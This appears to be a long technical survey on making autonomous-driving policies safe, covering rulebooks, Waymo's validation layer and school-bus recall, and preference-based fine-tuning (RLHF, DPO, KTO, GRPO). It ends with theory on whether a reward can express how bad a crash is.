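A check that only accepts or rejects plans cannot choose between them when none is acceptable. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, too close for the car to stop, and there is a solid line to the left. If the check forbids hitting people and crossing solid lines, it will reject both braking in lane and steering left round the pedestrian.

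*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used for such conflicts. Each trajectory gets a score for how badly it breaks each rule, and the rulebook orders the rules by priority without adding up the scores. One trajectory is better than another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-priority rule. The table applies this to three plans, with the highest-priority rule on the left.

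| Plan | Impact with a person | Distance over the solid line |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 18 km/h | 0 m |
| Brake and steer slightly left | none | 0.5 m |
| Brake and steer far left | none | 1.5 m |

Both plans that steer left rank above braking in lane, however far they cross the line, because avoiding people has a higher priority than staying behind the line. Of the two, steering slightly left crosses the line less, so the car should do that. If there were oncoming traffic, crossing the line might injure someone else, which would count under the first rule.

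The designer doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. Censi and colleagues also worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing priorities, so a developer could add one country's customs to a common set of rules without overturning the priorities in that set. But someone still has to decide the order of the rules and how to measure each violation.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a design that combines learning from reward with a separate check. It has three systems built on one large model. The Driver generates paths for the car, the Simulator provides traffic that reacts to the Driver, and the Critic evaluates how well the Driver did. The Driver trains by reinforcement learning in the Simulator. The Critic also searches recordings from the road for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives to that driving,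 trains the Driver on them, and tests the result in simulation before release.

The car also has what Waymo calls a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer". Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes including this layer as "non-negotiable". The layer checks every path the Driver proposes against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws", and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

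Unlike the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, this layer is partly learned. Waymo calls it "AI-based" and writes that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. That may help it judge situations that no simple formula covers, but the argument that a checker can be small enough to prove correct does not obviously apply to a partly learned one.

According to Waymo, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework" without the Critic. But both come from the same underlying model, so they may share some of its blind spots.

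Waymo's system as a whole has a good safety record. The company reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles (about 435 million km) without a driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities, or 841 fewer. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, it estimates a reduction of 95 per cent, or 55 fewer. This implies about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

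Independent analysis gives similar but less uniform results. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Overall, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, but in Austin it was higher.

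These figures are strong evidence that a system with this design can drive more safely than people. They are weaker evidence for the validation layer, because they also reflect the sensors, the maps, the trained Driver and the choice of where to operate. A count of the times the layer rejected a path that would have led to a crash would be better evidence for the layer.

### The school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and remain stopped for a school bus displaying its stop signals. The rule involves no trade-off between progress and risk, so it seems ideal for a check outside the policy. From September 2025, however, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to Waymo, cited 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. The district had asked Waymo to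 stop operating when pupils usually board and leave their buses.

Waymo explained the behaviour in its recall filing that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had features to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had caused no such problem until an August 2025 release changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and it had finished installing a fix by 17 November.

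The fix stopped the software from prioritising moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. This is analogous to a rulebook in which two rules conflict and the wrong one takes priority. However, Waymo's filing names only the driving software as a whole, not the part that contained the features, so it gives no grounds for blaming a reward or the validation layer.

When it announced the recall, Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The incidents continued, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported in January that the Austin district's count had risen to 24.

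The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the later cases. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent Waymo's remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

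In this case, the car behaved correctly until a person gave it wrong information. Even a check that applied the law perfectly would have let the car proceed if the check had relied on that information. It is not known whether Waymo's validation layer relied on it, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (the date is from International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

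Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses, had received no citations since March, and would answer NHTSA's questions (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

It is unclear from either side's figures whether the fix helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA's review continued for nearly a year after it, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if they had become much rarer. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's notice, NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. Waymo's claim about citations doesn't establish that its cars no longer pass school buses, because the first incident in its own recall filing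 did not lead to a citation and the months since March include the summer holidays.

The case shows that a car can break a clear law even when its design includes a separate check. Neither the investigators nor Waymo has published the causes of the later incidents, so it isn't yet clear which part failed.

### What a check depends on

A check can reject a path that hits a pedestrian only if the pedestrian has been detected. If the policy and the check each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. If they rely on the same detection system, they will miss the same pedestrians, and the check will add nothing in those cases. Waymo says the part of its model that generates paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The validation layer may also have other sources of information, but its independence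 depends on how much it shares with the Waymo Driver.

A check also depends on predictions. According to Waymo, the features that made its cars move in the first school-bus incidents had been harmless until the predictions changed. A designer can avoid relying on predictions by assuming the worst, but then the car may hardly move. On a street lined with parked vehicles, a child might run out from any gap. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² would have to drive no faster than about 13 km/h to be sure of stopping within three metres. RSS tries to avoid this by limiting the worst case to what other people can reasonably be expected to do, but someone has to decide what is reasonable.

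Large safety margins cause trouble in traffic too. If a car leaves a gap of 56.5 metres on a busy road, other drivers will move into it, and the car will have to fall back each time. Stopping is not always safe either, since a car that brakes hard for a false alarm may be hit from behind, and one that stays stopped may block an ambulance. Waymo's features for priority vehicles were meant to prevent such blocking. Each such exception makes a simple rule more complicated, and the software may apply the exception at the wrong time.

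Some rules are hard to check. For example, a shield that made cars yield at stop lines would need a general test for yielding, which the Tartu group could not find.

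## The view that safe behaviour should be learned from human preferences

People often recognise good driving that they can't define, and this is the main reason for fine-tuning policies on human judgements. Yielding is hard to define in code, for example, but most drivers watching a recording of a junction could probably say whether a car had yielded. *Optimizing Autonomous Driving for Safety* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that earns its reward by avoiding a collision but changes lanes so fast that it frightens the person inside. A designer who had foreseen this could have written a penalty for it, but even if nobody had, a passenger who saw that lane change next to a gentler one could pick the better of the two.

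Recorded driving also contains human judgement, but imitation makes poor use of it. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking. A planned path that stops slightly short of where the human driver stopped is usually safe, while one that overshoots by the same distance may hit the vehicle in front. A standard imitation loss penalises both equally, because it measures only the distance from the human's path. A judgement that the shorter path is better adds the missing information about safety.

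Comparing two drives is also easier for people than scoring them. A rater doesn't have to decide how many metres of progress would make up for a sudden jolt, the kind of trade-off that the reward designers in Knox and colleagues' audit got wrong.

### From comparisons to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent on it, in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. Developers of language models later used the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make their models follow instructions. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2024 that driving researchers still seldom used it, because nobody can give a preference for every frame of a drive. They proposed inferring preferences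 from sensors worn by people in a simulator, so that a jump in heart rate during a manoeuvre would count against that manoeuvre, but they had not yet trained a policy this way.

To fit a reward to comparisons, researchers need a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two trajectories. If the rewards are equal, the model predicts that people will choose each trajectory half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that 73 per cent will choose A, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. The model therefore allows for disagreement and mistakes, which it treats as more likely when the trajectories have similar rewards.

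The reward model is a network that takes in a trajectory and outputs r. Training adjusts it to minimise, over all the comparisons,

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the network gives the preferred drive a reward 1 higher than the other drive's, and 1.31 if the reward is 1 lower.

This loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every drive doesn't change it. One choice between two long clips also leaves many ways to divide the reward among their steps. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by penalising step rewards that are large or change abruptly. They also ask people for the reason behind each choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and train the network to predict these reasons as well.

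In one experiment, people made 350 comparisons of routes that a simulated off-road robot took between obstacles. Adding a reward learned from these comparisons to the original hand-written one raised the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without a collision from 67.5 to 77.5 per cent. The test covered only four obstacle layouts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The hand-written reward also kept its large penalties for collisions and for leaving the area, so the comparisons refined a policy that was already penalised for crashing.

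When a policy trains on a learned reward, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with. For a scene x and a planned path y, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new policy makes a path ten times as probable as before, that path has to earn an extra 2.3β in reward to be worth it. Averaged over the policy's own paths, the log term is the KL divergence that self-play researchers used to keep cars close to human habits. Here it also keeps the policy near the kind of behaviour that people compared, because the reward model may be badly wrong elsewhere and a policy can exploit its errors.

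### Training on the comparisons directly

Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that developers can skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the fact that the objective above has a known solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

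r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Every policy is thus the best one for some reward, and the reward can be read off from how far the policy has moved away from its starting point. Z(x) is the same for all paths in a scene, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another. Substituting this expression for r in the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

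L = −log σ( β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

In driving, x is what the car observes, y_w is the preferred path for the next few seconds, and y_l is the rejected one. The first log term measures how much more probable the preferred path has become since fine-tuning began, and the second does the same for the rejected path. The loss falls as the first term increases relative to the second. The planner must assign a probability to each path to calculate the loss. Many planners do this by choosing from a fixed list of typical paths, much as a language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary.

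Suppose a car is behind a cyclist. In the preferred path it waits, and in the rejected one it squeezes past. The starting policy gives waiting a probability of 2 per cent and squeezing past 4 per cent. The ratio of each path's current probability to its starting probability begins at 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the ratios become 2 for waiting and ½ for squeezing past. With β = 1, the loss drops to 0.22, so further change would gain little. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it drops only to 0.63, and training will keep pushing the two probabilities apart. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from where it started.

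The loss depends only on the gap between the two log terms, so it can fall even while the preferred path becomes less probable, as long as the rejected path loses probability faster. This may be one reason driving researchers usually keep some imitation in the training.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only individual paths labelled good or bad, not pairs. It compares the same log ratio, log(π/π_ref), with a reference level z. The loss falls when a good path's log ratio rises above z or a bad path's falls below it. A developer can therefore use every labelled path in a scene, even if all of them are bad.

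Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), another method that driving researchers took from language models, uses scores. The policy generates a group of paths for one scene, and each path's score r_k becomes an advantage:

A_k = (r_k − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes paths with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. Unlike PPO, this does not require a second network to estimate how good each situation is. If six of eight paths score 0.9 and the other two crash and score 0, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73. The advantages would be the same if the two worse paths had scored 0.88, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference.

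### Pairs chosen by a written score

None of these methods requires a person to make the comparison. DPO needs one path labelled better and one labelled worse, and any procedure can supply the labels. Yang and colleagues therefore call the construction of pairs the central design choice in preference-based driving. Several systems use a hand-written safety score to construct the pairs.

Shang and colleagues did so with PDMS, the benchmark score that drops to zero if the car causes a collision with a road user or leaves the road. Their planner chooses among 8,192 paths derived from human driving. They first trained it to favour paths with a high combined score:

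0.1 × log(similarity to the human driver's path) + log(PDMS)

In the DPO stage, the planner proposes 1,024 paths for a scene. The preferred path is the one with the highest combined score. The rejected path is the one closest to the human driver's among those with a PDMS below 0.3. The planner learns from these pairs to avoid paths that look human but end in a collision or off the road. Nobody reviews the paths, and the only human judgement comes from the recording of what one driver did.

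| Training signal | No at-fault collision | Staying on the road | Progress | Time to collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| PDMS only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

DPO added 1.2 points of PDMS and improved both safety multipliers. Most of the gain came from the choice of rejected path, since it was only 0.5 when Shang and colleagues simply paired the paths with the highest and lowest combined scores. The full gain is about twice the standard deviation that *NAVSIM* found between training runs of one planner, so it is probably real, but a single run isn't enough to determine its size.

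However, PDMS both produced the labels and measured the result. The experiment is good evidence that DPO can optimise PDMS, but it doesn't test whether people would prefer the planner's driving. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that PDMS is a predefined weighted score that can't capture every risk. The second row of the table shows what may happen when only the score guides training. That planner lost about twice as many points for collisions as the one that only imitated people, but still had a much higher PDMS.

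A later planner applies KTO in a similar way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, wanted to use more of the available paths than strict pairs allow. For each scene they keep the quarter of the candidates closest to the expert's path and score them with

0.1·log(imitation) + 0.5·log NC + 0.5·log DAC + log((5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12)

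The terms after the first are the components of PDMS. Paths scoring above −0.6 count as good, those below −1.0 count as bad, and those in between set the reference level z. Chen and colleagues chose both thresholds empirically and describe the good paths as strictly safe. But hitting a static object gives an NC of 0.5, which lowers the score by only 0.35. A path that did this and was otherwise perfect would still count as good if its imitation term lowered the score by less than 0.25, though a person shown that path would presumably object.

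Fine-tuning raised PDMS from 88.3 to 89.6. Part of the gain may not come from KTO, because the fine-tuning also trained the planner to predict the score directly, and the paper does not report results for that training alone.

In both systems, "preference" refers to the form of the loss, while the labels come from the benchmark's written specification. The specification's omissions and tolerance of risk therefore remain, but they are harder to see.

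### Takeovers as preferences

A safety driver who takes control of a test car has in effect judged that the car's next action would be worse than their own. These takeovers are a natural source of preference pairs, and they come from the situations where the policy is weakest.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, wanted to use such data but found that no company had published any, so they simulated the driver as well, using PDM-Lite, the rule-based planner that outscored Jaeger and colleagues' learned policy. PDM-Lite reads the true positions of everything on the road from the simulator. It runs in the background while the policy being trained drives, and takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount. At each recorded moment, PDM-Lite's action is the preferred one and the policy's most probable action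 is the rejected one.

The policy first imitates PDM-Lite's corrections, as in DAgger, and then trains on the preference pairs with a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy. Repeating this with fresh takeovers raised its driving score from 61.8 to 71.4 and the share of routes it finished without a violation from 25 to 41 per cent. In a separate comparison, imitation alone raised the score to 63.6, training on the pairs alone raised it to 63.4, and combining them raised it to 65.9. The pairs evidently add something to imitation, but their preferences come from PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with perfect perception. Training on them also can't make up for what the policy doesn't perceive. The underlying model detects traffic lights but doesn't recognise their colour, and the car still has trouble setting off again at signalled junctions.

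*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) used real people to supervise a simulated car. A person holding a gamepad watches a screen that shows where the car will be over the next second if it continues its current action. If the predicted path leads to a crash, the person takes control. The method then assumes that the person's action would also have been better than the car's at each of the next four predicted positions, and adds all of these comparisons as preference pairs. The policy can then learn about dangerous positions that the car never reached.

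The assumption becomes less plausible further ahead, since the right correction now may be wrong half a second later. Looking further ahead covers more of the states that the policy will visit but makes the labels less accurate, and Cai and colleagues prove a bound that reflects both effects. In their driving tests, looking four steps ahead worked best.

After 10,000 steps of training, which took 12 minutes, the policy succeeded in 76 per cent of test drives. The best earlier method reached 46 per cent with the same amount of training, and needed the person to drive for 4,900 steps instead of 2,900. The human expert succeeded in 95 per cent.

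To test which part of the method mattered, Cai and colleagues replaced the person with a trained network. The policy succeeded in 42 per cent of drives with imitation alone, 4 per cent with the pairs alone, and 81 per cent with both. The network had learned to drive with PPO-Lagrangian, the constrained method from an earlier section, and it took over whenever the predicted path included a crash, left the road or was too slow. So even here, the detailed evidence about the pairs comes from labels that follow a written rule. The main result, which used a person, is the best evidence among these systems that human judgement can teach a policy to avoid danger, although the danger was an imminent crash in a simulator, shown on the person's screen.

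### A vision-language model as the judge

In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), all but one of them at Waymo, replaced the human judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that works with both images and text. Their planner generates 12 possible paths for each scene. Gemini receives camera images from the past four seconds, the car's speed and route, and an overhead view of each path. The prompt takes it through fixed steps, including describing the scene, predicting what others will do and identifying risks, before asking it to choose a path. The researchers then pair the chosen path with each of the other 11 for DPO.

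Waymo had published a set of scenes in which human raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, and Xu and colleagues used these scores to test the result.

| Fine-tuning | Rater score |
|---|---|
| None | 7.29 |
| DPO on Gemini's choices | 7.44 |
| Imitating the path that raters scored highest | 7.84 |
| Imitation, then DPO on the raters' own rankings | 8.01 |
| Imitation, then DPO on Gemini's choices | 8.16 |

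Nearly two-thirds of the total gain came from imitating paths that people had rated highly. Without that step, Gemini's choices helped little and moved the planned paths further from the best human-rated ones. After it, they helped slightly more than the raters' rankings did. But Gemini supplied 11 pairs per scene, all among paths that the planner had generated, while the raters' scores gave at most three, so this doesn't mean that Gemini is a better judge than a person. The paths that Gemini picked averaged 7.30 when Xu and colleagues scored them directly, compared with 7.23 for those to which the untuned planner gave the highest probability. The researchers attribute the small difference partly to the rater score, which doesn't increase when a path that is already close enough to a rated one gets closer.

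This method doesn't use a formula for safety, but it still relies on a specification. Part of it is in the prompt, which describes what Gemini should look for, and the rest is in what Gemini learned about driving from its training data, which is harder to inspect than a formula. The tests also compared planned paths with recordings, so they didn't show how the planner would handle situations created by its own choices.

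In one of the paper's illustrations, a pedestrian is walking across the road where there is no crossing and has almost reached the other side. The untuned planner holds back, while the fine-tuned one drives on more quickly, as the raters preferred. That may well be better driving, but it improves efficiency, not safety.

### Driving style and driving safety

Much of the work that uses human preferences for driving concerns style. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to make a planner drive more aggressively. To find situations where style matters, they used data from the carmaker Li Auto on when drivers had taken over, for example because the car was too conservative. They then labelled the data partly automatically, with random manual checks, and obtained about 4,500 clips of aggressive human driving.

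In training, their planner generates eight paths for each scene, and each path earns a higher reward the closer it is to what the aggressive human driver did. GRPO updates the planner using these rewards, while a further loss keeps it close to its original behaviour. Despite the title, the training involves no comparisons and no reward model. Five professional annotators then compared the fine-tuned planner's paths with the original's, without knowing which was which, in 199 scenes where the original had been far from the desired style. They judged the fine-tuned planner to match the style at least as well in 75 per cent of cases. The figure for ordinary supervised training on the same clips was 65 per cent.

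In one example, the original planner follows people on the road ahead, while the fine-tuned planner passes them in the oncoming lane as a vehicle approaches. Annotators judged whether a path suited an aggressive style, so a riskier manoeuvre could count in its favour. The paper also reports a PDMS of 93.95, well above its rivals, but for a planner that was trained without the Li Auto data and picked the best of 100 sampled paths. That score is evidence about the planner's design and sampling, not about how safely the car drives after learning to be aggressive.

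Other projects try to match the individual driver. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) tested a personalised planner with 50 people, and 76 per cent preferred it to the baseline on one route and 72 per cent on another. *Drive My Way* (2026) asked people whether the driving in video clips matched the instructed style (conservative, neutral or aggressive), and its system matched better than two earlier ones. These results come from real human preferences and show that planners can learn differences that would be tedious to write down. They don't show that the planners crash less, because participants weren't asked to judge that.

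Drivers may not want a car that drives as they do. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites two studies in which drivers preferred a style like their own and two in which all the drivers wanted the system to drive more defensively than they did. A method that learns from people's manual driving would get the second group's preferences wrong, but one that learns from their judgments of the system's driving would not.

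Work in this area also uses written rules. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns a driver's style as a single number from comparisons, but uses a set of rules to make some of the comparisons because human labelling is expensive. *StyleDrive* (2025) measures success with a version of PDMS adjusted for the intended style.

### Rules for clear cases, people for unclear ones

Designers of these systems can reasonably answer the charge that their preferences are really rules by arguing that human judgement is scarce and should be used where rules fail. Human raters are not needed to establish that hitting a pedestrian is worse than not hitting one. A simulator can detect a collision on every path at almost no expense, whereas a person can compare only a few hundred paths. Yang and colleagues report that researchers often combine rules with learned rewards because fixed rules often miss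 qualities such as whether a lane change is natural and whether a car yields at the right time.

The experiments give this some support. Nayak and colleagues' robot kept its written penalties for collisions and learned from people how to choose among the remaining routes. In *DriveDPO*, combining the written score with human paths worked better than using either alone. Its DPO stage also deals almost entirely with clear cases, because a path that stays on the road and hits nothing scores below 0.3 only if it does badly on most of the other terms. The similarity term matters in less clear cases. For example, if the human driver stopped for someone waiting at the kerb, a path that drives on may have a higher PDMS but will be many metres from the recorded one.

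But a recording of one driver doesn't show whether another path would have been just as good or whether the driver was careless, which comparisons were supposed to establish. None of the systems that label paths with PDMS uses human judgements for the unclear cases, so the human part of the division of labour is largely missing.

The preferences that come from a written score also have to be right about the cases the score covers. PDMS ignores traffic lights, so a planner that takes its preferences from PDMS isn't trained to prefer stopping at a red light unless the recorded driver happened to stop. Human raters would notice the problem, but only if someone had decided that red lights were an unclear case and shown them both a path that stops and one that doesn't.

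Finally, designers have to decide how much weight to give human judgements relative to the rules. Nayak and colleagues multiply the learned reward by 0.2 before adding it to the written one, and Shang and colleagues give similarity to human driving a weight of 0.1. These hand-set weights determine how much similarity to human driving can make up for a lower safety score.

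## Can rewards or comparisons say how bad a crash is?

The four views differ on whether a single number can express how much worse a crash is than a late arrival. Designers can put safety into the reward only if such a number exists; otherwise they need constraints or outside checks. Even if it exists, someone has to find it, and developers who fine-tune on preferences hope to infer it from people's comparisons.

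Richard Sutton endorsed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions that preferences must meet for this to be true.

### Five conditions on preferences

The argument starts from a theorem about preferences among gambles, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. One such gamble is a trip that ends well with probability 0.99 and in a crash otherwise. The theorem has four conditions, called axioms.

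Completeness means that a person either prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence means that mixing the same third outcome into both gambles doesn't change the preference. A passenger who prefers a smooth trip to a jerky one should still prefer it when either trip would have a 50% chance of being cancelled. Continuity means that a break-even point always exists. If arriving is better than staying at home, and staying at home is better than crashing, then at some probability of a crash the trip is exactly as good as staying at home. That probability is the indifference point from the audit of driving rewards.

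If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, each outcome can be given a utility so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so the preferences determine how much worse a crash is than staying at home, relative to how much better arriving is.

A utility scores a whole drive, but a learner needs a reward for each step, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, adding the same opening minute to any two drives may shrink the strength of a person's preference between them by a factor γ, but what happens in that minute may not change the preference in any other way. They prove that a step-by-step reward can represent a person's preferences if and only if all five axioms hold. A version of the theorem exists in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer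 can check.

### A task that no reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes small tasks that break these conditions, one of which is easy to adapt to driving. A car on a test track passes two cones, each on the left or the right. Its owner has no preference between the sides but doesn't want the car to weave, so it should pass both cones on the same side. When the car reaches the second cone, its observation doesn't include which side of the first it passed. Let the reward be *a* for passing the first cone on the left and *b* for passing it on the right, and let *c* and *d* be the rewards for the same choices at the second.

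| Route | Wanted | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | yes | a + c |
| Right, right | yes | b + d |
| Left, right | no | a + d |
| Right, left | no | b + c |

The two wanted routes have a combined return of a + b + c + d, and so do the two unwanted ones. The wanted routes therefore can't both score higher than the unwanted ones, whatever numbers the designer picks.

The designer can fix this by adding to the observation the side on which the car passed the first cone, so that the reward can penalise switching. Many apparent limits of reward similarly come from what the designer left out of the state. But Abel and colleagues also found a limit that is harder to remove. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known environment, or reports that none exists. For some tasks, it finds a reward in each of two environments even though no single reward works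 in both. This matters for driving because a policy has to work on many roads that its designer has never seen.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Suppose a designer has several rewards, such as one for safety and one for progress, and a rule for ranking policies by how they score on each. If a single reward can reproduce that ranking, a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. So, except in trivial cases, no single reward can reproduce the ranking from a rule that maximises progress among policies that meet a safety threshold, or from one that always puts safety first.

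They also consider instructions about what could happen, such as never entering a state from which an unsafe one is quickly reachable. A reward can express such an instruction in any one environment, but no single reward expresses it in all of them. For example, the safe distance from a stationary lorry is about three times as long on ice as on a dry road. A reward that penalises being too close would need a different distance for each surface, unless the observation includes the road's grip.

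These results depend on a strict definition of success, in which the reward must rank every pair of policies correctly. Skalse and Abate chose this definition because training seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. If a designer only wants one particular policy to rank highest, a suitable reward always exists, provided that policy always takes the same action in the same state.

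### Absolute priority

Many people would say that safety comes first and speed second. Taken literally, this breaks the continuity axiom. Suppose arriving on time is better than arriving late, and arriving late is better than crashing. Continuity requires some probability of a crash at which a person would be indifferent between arriving late safely and taking the risk to be on time. If safety has absolute priority, arriving late is better at any risk above zero, and being on time is better at zero risk. No probability makes the two options equal, so no reward can represent the preference. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that dropping continuity leads to utilities with several components instead of one.

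The usual reply is that no sane person has such preferences. A car that put safety strictly first would never leave its parking space if staying there were even slightly safer. On the road, it would slow to walking pace to lower the chance of a crash from one in a billion to one in two billion. Speed would matter only when two options were exactly equally safe, which hardly ever happens. In their audit, Knox and colleagues defend trade-offs more generally. They argue that a reward for saving fuel could in principle discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but that with the correct weight on fuel the effect on collisions would be negligible, and that trading off things that matter can leave people better off.

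A large penalty also comes close to giving crash avoidance absolute priority over progress. Suppose a trip can earn at most 10 for progress and a crash subtracts a million. A policy then scores higher than another, however slow it is, if its crash probability is lower by more than one in 100,000. Progress can decide the ranking only when the difference in risk is smaller. Skalse and Abate leave open how much harm such an approximation could do in general. For crashes, the practical obstacle is learning from a huge penalty that almost never occurs, a problem reward designers already face.

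Bowling and colleagues show that constraints violate the axioms in another way. In the section on constraints, the cautious policy earned 6 and never collided, while the fast one earned 10 but collided in a fifth of its drives, twice the limit, so the cautious policy ranks higher. Replacing each policy with a coin toss between itself and the cautious policy reverses the order, which the independence axiom forbids. The toss between the fast and cautious policies earns 8 on average and just meets the limit, so it ranks above the toss that leads to the cautious policy either way, which still earns 6.

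Whether this counts against constraints depends on whether the limit is meant to protect each passenger or only to cap a fleet's total collisions. Either way, the reward view is right that a single number can express how bad a crash is, provided it isn't infinitely bad, though choosing that number is harder.

### Pricing a crash from comparisons

Suppose raters watch pairs of clips. In some pairs the only difference is that one car crashes, and the raters prefer the crash-free drive 99.9 per cent of the time. In others, one car gets a kilometre further, and they prefer that car 73 per cent of the time. These percentages are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds:

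Crash: ln(0.999 / 0.001) = ln 999 ≈ 6.9

One kilometre: ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.0

In the fitted reward, the penalty for one crash equals the reward for about 7 km of progress, so a car that drives more than 7 km between crashes scores higher than one that stays parked. The raters were not asked whether they accept this trade-off, and hardly any of them would.

More data of the same kind would not correct the penalty for a crash. A reward gap of 14 would mean that raters choose the crash about once in 1.2 million comparisons, and for a gap of a million, the probability is too small to estimate from any data set. DPO has the same problem because its loss uses the same preference model.

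The calculation rests on three assumptions. One is that raters choose with equal noise in both kinds of pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites results showing that fitting the model recovers the true rewards if people choose as the model assumes. But someone who picks the crash once in a thousand times has probably pressed the wrong button. Raters would slip this way equally often whether the crash dented a bumper or killed someone, so both crashes would get a gap of about 6.9. More attentive raters can even make the estimate worse. If they notice the extra kilometre and choose it 99 per cent of the time, its gap rises to 4.6, and the crash becomes equivalent to only 1.5 km, although the raters' view of crashes hasn't changed.

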